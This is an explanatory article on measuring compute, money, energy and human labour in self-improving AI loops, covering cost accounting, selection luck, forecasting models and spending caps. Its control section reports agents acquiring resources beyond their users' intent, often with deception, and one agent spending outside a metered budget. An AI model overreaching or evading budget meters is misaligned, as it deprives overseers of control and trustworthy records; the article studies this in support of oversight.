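# Compute and energy accounting for self-improving AI: how to report resource use and check the reports

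## What a self-improvement claim says and where its costs arise

Compute and energy accounting for self-improving AI means recording how much computation, electricity, money and human work an AI system uses while it changes itself, and judging from that record what the changes are worth. These systems run a self-improvement loop, in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps some of them. A common example is a program that uses a language model to write software and sometimes rewrites its own source code. Its builders usually publish a test score from before the loop and a higher one from after it. Without figures for the resources the loop used, a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from a better design and how much from using more resources.

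The idea of self-improving AI is much older than any system that could carry it out. In the 1960s, I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber later described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Today's self-improvement loops use tests instead of proofs, and running those tests costs money.

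Research on such loops is now common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to mid-2026 by what the system improves. Of these, 393 cover systems that improve while in use, by revising their answers or by rewriting their own prompts, tools and stored skills. Another 340 cover models that train on data or rewards they generate themselves, 318 cover better evaluators (the tests or scoring programs that decide which version counts as better), and 139 cover systems that carry out AI research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety. In nearly all of this work, an automatic signal scores the changes and people audit the outcome. About 74 percent of the papers appeared in 2026, but the collection is a sample, and its searches favoured recent and active topics.

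*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a narrower count that shows a similar trend. A search of preprint titles and abstracts for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants found 173 records by 17 October 2026, 106 of them dated 1 September or later. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on the subject in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The organisers wanted "loops that actually get better" and evidence that they do. The call for papers on ICLR's workshop site listed six themes, including what changes in a system, how the changes come about, and evaluation, but cost was not among them.

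### What can change

In this literature, an agent is a language model plus a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by which of these parts they rewrite. SEAL changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training. It writes its own training material, trains on it, and uses the updated model's performance as the reward. GEPA rewrites prompts after reading records of earlier runs. ReasoningBank adds strategies extracted from successful and failed attempts to the agent's memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the harness code. Hyperagents also lets the system edit the component that proposes the edits, so the search procedure can change.

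A self-improving system's resource use depends on what it changes. Changing a model's weights requires training, which needs dedicated graphics processors (GPUs). When the system instead changes text or code around a frozen model, the added resource use comes mostly from more calls to that model.

A change also has to last. A model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake has improved one answer, and the next user gets the same model as before. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, therefore require a persistent effect on how the agent behaves. (Chen, Wang and Qu count answer revision as well, which is one reason their collection is so large.)

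In a self-improving system, the outer loop proposes and selects changes to the inner agent. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the mechanism in the outer loop the "improver" and point out that a system can keep producing better agents while its improver stays exactly as people wrote it. The two roles overlap in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where each agent edits its own code, but fixed, human-written code decides which agent edits next.

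### One round and its bill

Zhou and colleagues write a round of the loop as

$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t)))$$

where $A_t$ is the current system, $P$ produces a candidate (one proposed new version), $F$ returns the candidate together with feedback on it, and $R$ decides what to retain for the next round. In practice $F$ covers two activities with different costs, running the candidate on tasks and scoring the results.

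The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good system to walk through because its builders published both the procedure and the prices. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They ran 80 rounds against SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems from real code repositories. A round goes like this:

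1. Propose. The outer loop draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's weight in the draw is $s/(1+n)$, where $s$ rises with its test score and $n$ counts the working children it already has, so strong agents with few offspring come up most often. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes up one improvement as a feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code, and the result is the candidate.
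2. Run. The candidate attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40 percent and ranks in the archive's top two, it gets another 140.
3. Score. The benchmark's own test programs check each attempted fix.
4. Keep or discard. A candidate that compiles and can still edit code joins the archive, even with a poor score, because it may turn out to be a useful parent later. The loop throws the rest away.

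The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent over the 80 rounds.

Reports describe the resources used in a round of self-improvement in five units. A token is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes, and it is the usual unit of billing. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total measures the amount of computation. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, whether or not it was busy. A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a device drawing 1,000 watts uses in an hour. Dollar cost is what somebody paid for these resources, or would have paid at list prices, so it can fall when a provider cuts its rates even though the work stays the same. Converting between these units requires further facts about the model, the hardware and the price list.

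| Step | Tokens and GPU time | Processor time | Human labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first round | Trial runs and calibration | Setting up test environments | Writing the starting agent and the evaluator |
| Propose | Reading logs, writing the change; training, if weights change | Little | Usually none |
| Run | Every attempt at every task, by every candidate | Running tools, compilers and the candidate's code | Repairs when something breaks |
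| Score | Only if a model acts as judge | Test suites and simulations | Only if people grade |
| Keep or discard | Almost none | Almost none | Review of accepted changes |

Electricity has no column because it is a physical measure of the activity that all the machine columns already cover. The price of a rented processor normally includes electricity, so adding an electricity bill to a rental bill would count the same energy twice. Similarly, tokens and GPU time share a column because buying tokens from a provider means buying GPU time on its machines.

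Most of the money tends to go on testing. Zhang and colleagues put a full SWE-bench run at about USD 22,000 and two weeks, and a single 60-task test at about USD 350. They also report that 51.3 percent of the candidates, or 41 of 80, kept the ability to edit code. Sixty-task tests for those 41 alone would cost roughly USD 14,000, about two thirds of the cost of the whole run. The estimate is rough because some agents cost more per task than others, but it shows why a bill that covered only the winning agent and its ancestors would be far too low. Producing the 39 discarded candidates and beginning to test them also cost money.

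The number of rounds is a poor guide to cost. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run averages USD 275 a round. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports about USD 15 for a complete run of 30 self-improvements on four question-answering benchmarks, which is at most 50 cents a round. Even within Zhang and colleagues' work, 60 tasks from the Polyglot benchmark (shorter exercises in several programming languages) cost about USD 5 with a cheaper model, a seventieth of the SWE-bench cost.

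Some compute is used before the main loop starts, and it is easy to leave out of a report. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, built a loop that predicts which code edits are worth testing. They counted every call to the checking program, 9,280 per run on Polyglot. Of these, 7,680 were used to fit the predictor, 64 to test the starting agent, and 1,536 for the search that the predictor guided. A report that counted only from the first search step would have shown about a sixth of the total. Darzi and colleagues gave every method they compared the same full total.

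Machines don't log human labour by default. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop whose author reported about two human repairs to the harness for every skill change the loop accepted. The target task never succeeded in 123 rounds. Some of the fuller accounts of machine resource use also come from robotics. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes ENPIRE, a system that records robot and GPU utilisation, token consumption, and the time and tokens it needs to reach success.

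### Three claims that need different figures

"The system improved itself" can mean at least three things. The final agent may be better than the one the loop started with. The loop may have found that agent with fewer resources than another method would have used. Or the improved agent may be better at improving agents. Any of these can be true while the other two are false, and each requires its own resource figures.

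To show that the final agent is better than the initial one, a developer needs both agents' scores on held-out tasks (tasks that played no part in choosing the changes) and their execution costs, meaning what each spends per task. The cost of the search doesn't matter here, because an agent that was expensive to find can still be good. But some changes raise accuracy by using more tokens. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered that it could attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the initial one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Their best evidence for a real gain is a transfer test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which it had never seen, against 14.2 percent for the initial agent. This suggests that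 the evolved agent is better, but the per-task cost of both agents is needed to tell whether it is better per dollar.

To support the claim that the loop used fewer resources to find the agent than another method would have, a report needs the total resources used in the search, including those spent on rejected candidates, for the loop and at least one alternative, in the same unit. The Darwin Gödel Machine has weaker evidence for this claim. A version in which the original agent made all the edits reached 39.0 percent, and a version without the archive reached 23.0 percent, against 50.0 percent for the full system. But each of those runs cost about USD 10,000, compared with about USD 22,000 for the full system. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving at a higher price is preferable to one that stalls, and they report that gains in the fixed-editor version tapered off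 quickly. That argument is fair if the stall is permanent, but a USD 10,000 run can't show what the same method would have done with another USD 12,000.

Matching the number of candidates doesn't guarantee equal resource use either. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) compared a loop whose agents share experience with one modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which they ran for twice as many rounds so that both produced a comparable number of agents. The sharing loop scored 71.0 percent on SWE-bench, and the older design scored 56.7 percent. Matching the number of agents is much better than no matching at all, but each agent in the sharing loop reads the records of its whole parent group before proposing a change, which probably takes more tokens per proposal. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note more generally that matching proposals does not by itself match tokens, training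 compute or elapsed time, so a paper should name the quantity it matched. Of the 90 studies in their census that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 33 compared the loop with an alternative at a matched budget.

The claim that the improved agent is better at improving agents is the properly recursive one, and the hardest to test. Zhang and colleagues mostly assume it, on the grounds that editing one's own code is a coding task, so a better coder ought to be a better self-editor. This is plausible, and they have some evidence for it, since 51.3 percent of the full system's candidates worked, against 32.5 percent when the original agent did all the editing. But the two runs were editing different agents, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng use a small example to show how this can mislead. Suppose two agents both score zero, and any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the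 second. If the old improver edits the first agent and the new improver edits the second, their gains will differ by 0.7, even though neither improver is better than the other.

The remedy is to give the old and new improvers identical copies of one starting agent and the same budget, then test what each produces. In such a test of MetaRSI, one of the systems in the census, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran such a comparison at a matched budget. Another system, AIDE², was tested with both improvers starting from the same agent, and its builders called the result inconclusive. Reports should give both the budget each improver had and the amount it used, because one improver may stop well short of the limit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) asks for actual resource use for this kind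 of comparison, along with the uncertainty across independent runs.

Even a clearly better improver may not be worth the cost of making it. If the upgrade costs USD 5,000 and saves USD 500 on each later run, it breaks even on the tenth run, and a project that needs only three runs would have spent less by keeping the old improver. This calculation requires what Chen, Zhu and Zheng call end-to-end cost, which includes evaluator calls, data, failed candidates and human work.

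## Why unbounded compute is a concern

A self-improvement loop has unbounded compute when nobody set a limit on its compute use before it started. Every run stops eventually, often because the money runs out or because somebody likes the latest score, and the second reason makes that score hard to interpret. The missing limit also makes it harder to forecast AI progress, control the system, and repeat the work.

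### Repeated trying raises scores

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 2 percent and $n$ = 100, $0.98^{100}$ is about 0.13, so $P$ is about 87 percent. A report that gave 2 percent before the loop and 87 percent after it, but left out the number of attempts, would seem to describe a large improvement even though the agent hasn't changed.

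For small $p$ the formula is close to $1-e^{-np}$, which depends only on the product of $n$ and $p$. An agent that is twice as good and makes half as many attempts ($p$ = 4 percent, $n$ = 50) also scores 87 percent. So a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the ability or the number of attempts doubled.

The 87 percent is misleading if the correct answers were available only during the experiment, because users then can't tell which attempt worked. If a coding task comes with tests that users can run too, trying 100 times is a legitimate, though expensive, way to solve it. The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If half the tasks are impossible for the agent and it solves the other half 4 percent of the time, its score on one attempt is still 2 percent, but 100 attempts raise it to only 49 percent. Benchmarks usually mix easy and impossible tasks, so retrying tends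 to help less than the formula predicts.

A loop also selects among candidates, and selection raises the best score even when all the candidates are equally good. If measurement noise is normally distributed, each score is $\mu + \sigma Z$, where $\mu$ is the candidates' shared true ability, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $Z$ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The probability that all $n$ scores fall below $\mu + z\sigma$ is $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a single draw falls below $z$. Setting $\Phi(z)^{100} = 1/2$ gives $z \approx 2.46$, so the median best score among 100 candidates is about 2.46 standard deviations above their true ability. The mean is slightly higher, at about 2.5.

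If 100 identical agents each take a 60-task benchmark and have a 20 percent chance of passing each task, the standard deviation of a score is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/60}$, or 5.2 percentage points. The top agent will therefore score about 33 percent, but its expected score on 60 new tasks is still 20 percent.

| Attempts or candidates | Chance of at least one success when p = 2% | Average best score among equal candidates |
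| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | At the true ability |
| 10 | 18% | 1.5 standard deviations above |
| 100 | 87% | 2.5 standard deviations above |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.2 standard deviations above |

The values in the last column keep growing, though slowly, so a loop with no limit can keep setting records without improving anything. Longer tests reduce the effect. With 200 tasks and the same 20 percent ability, the best of 80 equal agents would gain about 7 points from luck, far too little to explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise of 30 points. Luck is a much more plausible explanation for a rise of 3 or 4 points.

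In *Athanor* (2026), a team of AI agents runs training experiments. The curve of the best score so far uses single evaluations, so it probably contains some luck. The final submission also has an average over three random seeds, which is more trustworthy, although a third of the luck remains if the lucky evaluation is one of the three. Retesting removes the selection effect, but judging whether the loop was worth running requires a comparison with independent sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

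### Forecasting needs to separate effort from compute

Forecasters want to know whether AI systems that help with AI research will make progress speed up by itself. The answer depends on how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, so missing resource figures are also a problem for them.

A simple model starts with algorithmic efficiency, $A$. If $A$ doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Its rate of improvement, $\dot{A}$, is

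$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder, and $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps. If AI systems do some of the research, $R$ also depends on their capability, $C$, which in turn depends on $A$.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration with no growth in human labour or training compute. They use elasticities: $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage rise in $C$ when $A$ rises by one percent, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage rise in $R$ when $C$ rises by one percent. A one percent rise in $A$ therefore raises $\dot{A}$ by $\phi + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent. If that is more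 than one percent, the growth rate itself rises. For $\phi$ below 1, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Under steady growth, the first term equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

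Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude while the company's models gained 16 points, which gives $(\ln 4)/16$, or about 0.09 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

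The conclusion is fragile because it rests on resource figures that the laboratories mostly don't publish. Research effort should include the compute that AI systems use while doing research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on it. They cite a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew fivefold a year, the first term would fall to 0.68 and the threshold would rise to about 23 percent. But one estimate they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would exceed it.

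#### Can researchers replace compute?

Research effort needs ideas and chips to test them on. If $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $K$ is compute for experiments, a common way to combine them is

$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When $\rho$ is negative, a fixed amount of either input limits research effort, $R$, however much the other grows. If $K$ stays at 1 and $L$ grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero and $R$ approaches a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$. Starting from $L$ = 1, a $\rho$ of −0.4 (close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing) means research effort can never exceed about 6 times its starting level. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times, and at 0 there is no ceiling.

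According to one economic argument, compute would limit runaway self-improvement. Millions of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips, and because ideas get harder to find, progress would slow once they were using those chips as well as possible.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms loosen the limit compute places on AI progress, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets researchers run twice as many experiments at the same capability level on the same hardware. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments the world could run close in size to the largest models has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down. This is a good reply to the strong version of the objection that useful experiments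 have to be close to that size. Forethought also estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That estimate has less support, since it comes from a self-described rough note and rests largely on judgement about what abundant AI researchers could do.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily compute and research staff can replace each other, based on how four laboratories changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. It reports an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means the inputs replace each other easily and 0 means they don't replace each other at all. Counting raw compute gave 2.58. Counting the number of experiments near the size of the largest models gave −0.10, which is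 impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Runaway self-improvement on fixed hardware is possible under the first estimate but nearly ruled out under the second.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI, they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every firm in every year. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. The two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out of their calculation, but a change in the ratio over the years would not, and nobody outside the firms can say whether the ratio changed.

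Some improvements also pay off only with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale from the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If future improvements also need large scale, inventing them on fixed hardware would bring less benefit than the simple model predicts. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit that more chips wouldn't remove. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work. If methods for dividing the work improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecast still holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer, and if they improve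 much more slowly, research gets faster without accelerating indefinitely.

Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarised its main points in a note for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also want laboratories to release more data. That request seems right, because plausible changes to one input can reverse the paper's result.

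Compute records also matter for explaining past progress. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. It therefore counts a recursive gain only when a successor system can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is research compute. In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress only 46 percent faster. AI's own share of Anthropic's speed-up falls from 80 percent to under 50 percent when the calculation includes the growth in research compute that AI help would encourage.

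### Control and spending limits

A self-improvement loop acts many times without a person approving each step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid full recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A spending limit is a small part of such oversight, but an outsider can check it.

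Agents aren't good at setting their own compute limits. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether five leading models could estimate, while working on a task, how much more budget they would need. The models' estimates were too optimistic, and they were slow to detect that a task was failing. Strong task performance didn't guarantee good budget estimates.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It scores how far each agent overreached, which includes acquiring or using resources the agent wasn't meant to, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). In 25 of the 44, the agent combined overreach with some deception. These figures don't show how common such behaviour is, because METR picked the 18 most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the others from what companies had published.

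A more direct example of overspending comes from *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a research environment in which one AI agent tries to improve another AI system on a fixed budget. The agent uses training, testing and other services through a shared gatekeeper, which checks the agent's permissions and remaining money before each call and records the cost in an itemised ledger afterwards. When the money runs out, the agent can't start anything else that costs money, and the platform stops any training run in progress. Even so, one agent spent about six cents outside the metered budget, and Meng and colleagues stopped that run and excluded it. The amount was trivial, but a cap only covers spending that passes through the meter, and another unmetered route could have cost more.

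Spending can also exceed a cap when the system deducts costs too late. Suppose USD 10 remains and an agent starts five jobs at once, each costing USD 8. If the system checks the balance when a job starts but deducts the cost when it ends, all five jobs pass the check and the bill is USD 40. Reserving the expected cost before each job starts prevents this, provided the estimate is good and the reservation survives a crash. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) tests this kind of failure in simulation, checking whether the total of finished and unfinished charges stays under the cap when a run crashes or prices change.

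Even a perfect cap limits only spending, and an agent can delete the wrong files or cheat on a test for a few cents. A spending record doesn't prevent such actions either, but it lets people find out what happened, as long as the agent can't edit it. No agent in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. METR also says it can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

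Limits on compute also have a mathematical justification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a self-improvement loop with a test that must always reach a verdict on a proposed change. If programs can run for any length of time and proposals can adapt to the test, no such test can accept every improvement and reject every other change. With a time limit and a finite number of candidates, such a test is possible, because it can run every candidate up to the limit and compare the scores. The guarantee covers only performance within that limit, so the test may still reject a program that needs longer to show its advantage.

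### Access and energy

Rerunning an expensive loop to check its result is also expensive. *Athanor*'s single research campaign used about USD 10,800 of GPU time at rental prices, plus USD 1,074 of model calls. Repeating it five times to see how much the result varies would cost about USD 59,000. Five repeats of one RSIGym run at its USD 500 limit would cost at most USD 2,500 in platform services. A university group might be able to afford the smaller sum, so a stated limit can allow others to check a result they would otherwise have to take on trust.

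Almost no one outside the largest laboratories has enough compute to repeat their work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Outsiders therefore have to rely on records, which may be confidential. METR had unusually good access when it examined Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry for a company that thinks speed is dangerous, but the redactions leave readers unable to check much of the report's reasoning.

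Energy is a weaker objection to any one research loop. *Athanor* had 3,315 GPU-hours available. If each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment drew one kilowatt, the campaign would have used about 3,300 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost USD 330, around 3 percent of the GPU bill. A dollar budget therefore gives people little reason to save energy, so a separate energy figure is useful even when the amount is small.

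The objection is stronger when many loops run at once and each success is a reason to start more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses an unprecedented rise in world energy consumption as one sign of extremely rapid growth.

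### A low cap can hide what a system can do

An agent tested on a small budget may also fail at a task it could complete with more attempts. If it has a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, it has only an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a test that allows 10 attempts. Someone with ten times the money could pay for 100 attempts and, if they can recognise success, would have an 87 percent chance. If the task is dangerous, the tester has badly underestimated the risk.

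Experiments with self-improvement loops show the same problem. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a loop that writes and revises instructions for an agent. Agents passed 12.5 percent of test runs without these instructions, 47.5 percent when the loop could try one candidate set, and 82.5 percent when it could try eight. The tasks came from a subset on which searching had already helped a lot, so the typical gain is probably smaller. In RSIGym, raising the budget from USD 500 to USD 1,000 improved the result in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark that Meng and colleagues tried.

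A test with a small budget can also overstate how well an AI system compares with people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the level of spending above which human work gives better value than an AI agent's. METR had found that agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. A test that stopped at a low budget would miss the point where people start to do better.

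Developers should state a compute budget in advance and then vary it. A developer who expects to spend USD 500 could also report results at USD 250 and USD 1,000, using fresh runs on the same held-out tasks each time. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the system can do.

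## Deciding what to count

Readers can't interpret a budget or a total without knowing which activities it covers. The system boundary is a report's statement of which activities it counts and which it leaves out. Moving the boundary can change a total far more than measurement error can.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, lists the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek: 2.664 million for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for later training. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or USD 5.576 million at an assumed rental price of USD 2 per GPU-hour. Right after the total, DeepSeek states that it covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (tests that remove or change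 one part of a design to see whether it matters).

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost misleadingly low because the model learned partly from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, whose training cost isn't included. This criticism is partly fair. DeepSeek said the figure left out research costs, but its list of exclusions doesn't mention R1.

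The research left out of DeepSeek's figure probably cost more than the training it covers. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, a total that included research would be between USD 25 million and USD 58 million. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows its actual share, and the estimates for the other companies are rough.

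### Costs during the run

As the Darwin Gödel Machine's bill showed, counting only the final agent and its ancestors greatly understates the search's total. That figure is still useful to someone who already knows which steps succeeded and wants to repeat them.

Any claim about how well a loop searches has to count the resources used on rejected candidates, because the builder couldn't know in advance which ones would fail. Otherwise a loop that tries 1,000 random edits and keeps one would appear to use as few resources as a loop that finds the same edit on its first attempt.

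Whether to count a crashed run depends on what caused it. The builder should count crashes that the loop caused, because a system that rewrites its own code can break itself, and a method that often does this uses more compute and energy. The builder should list accidents such as power cuts separately, because the method didn't cause them and another team wouldn't expect to have the same ones. If the builder ran the whole loop three times and published the best result, the total should also include the other two runs, for the same reason that it includes rejected candidates.

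Reports on ordinary model training can arguably leave out evaluation, since a test given after training doesn't improve the model. In a self-improvement loop, test results determine which candidates are kept, so testing counts as part of the search. A final test on held-out tasks doesn't affect the search, so the report can list it on its own line.

The outer loop also makes model calls to explore the code, write changes and check them. These calls can be a large cost, though builders may think of them as overhead, particularly if the inner agent uses far more tokens. When the outer loop uses an expensive model to improve a cheap agent, some of the improvement comes from paying for the expensive model. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) itemises a total of USD 7,703 for a project in which AI agents worked on computer models of cells.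 The agents' calls to DeepSeek models account for USD 3,339, or 43 percent, which a report of GPU time alone would have left out.

### Costs before the run

Before the run they report, builders usually try out prompts, settings and versions of the evaluator. Leaving this tuning out of the count favours whichever method its builders tuned most. Counting all of it toward one result can seem unfair, because some of what builders learn will be useful in later projects, and it can be hard to say when a project began. But the amounts can be large. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a language model design that reuses its own layers, reports about 3,700 GPU-hours for the published experiments and another 7,000 for exploratory and unpublished ones, so the published experiments used only about 35 percent of the project's total.

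Builders can't count resource use they didn't log, though they can sometimes estimate it. The virtual cell project has no record of GPU use in its warm-up period, so its total excludes that period. Some later training jobs also had no central log, but the paper estimates how much they would add. Applying a measured average to the whole period would raise the total from 2,020 GPU-hours to 2,146, or about 6 percent. At the paper's price of USD 2 an hour, that would add about USD 250. Readers can use this estimate to judge whether the later gap matters, but they have no estimate for the warm-up.

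Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Developers who reuse published synthetic data use no compute to generate it, and may be unable to find out how much was originally used. Generating new data for a project can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25 percent of the model's pre-training compute, though phi-4 is an extreme case. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) also counts discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10. The same reasoning applies to rejected candidates in a self-improvement loop.

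In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. This can make the student seem to need very little compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. But one teacher may have many students, and adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same work many times. A sensible compromise is to count the compute used to generate the outputs each student learned from, plus a stated share of the teacher's training compute. If the builder bought the outputs from a provider, the price probably already covers some of that training.

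A loop may also start from an open model that somebody else trained. Casper and colleagues would leave out the resources used to train that model, because reliable figures are often unavailable and anybody can start from it. This works well when every method in a comparison starts from the same model. When they start from different models, a loop can look efficient because it started from a better one, so the report has to name the starting model even if it leaves out the resources used to train it.

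If developers don't have to count the compute used to train publicly available models, a company could release a half-finished model, download it again and leave its training compute out of the total. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before development began.

### Hardware and people

Making a GPU takes energy and materials. A dollar account based on rental prices already covers them, because the owner has to recover the purchase price. An account of electricity or carbon emissions doesn't, so the AI's builder has to add a share of the energy or emissions from manufacturing, or state that it's missing. The main argument against adding this share is that the figures are uncertain and the builder has little control over them.

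Human labour is also hard to count. Wages differ between countries, few researchers log their hours, and there's no sensible way to convert an hour of work into FLOP. Casper and colleagues leave out labour, general operations and hardware purchases, though they count human-made data as a cost. Leaving out labour may be acceptable for a law about large models, but when builders say their system improves itself, the hours people spend repairing it are direct evidence about that claim. The report should include them, in hours rather than dollars to avoid most of the problem with wages.

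### Seven principles and a narrower rule

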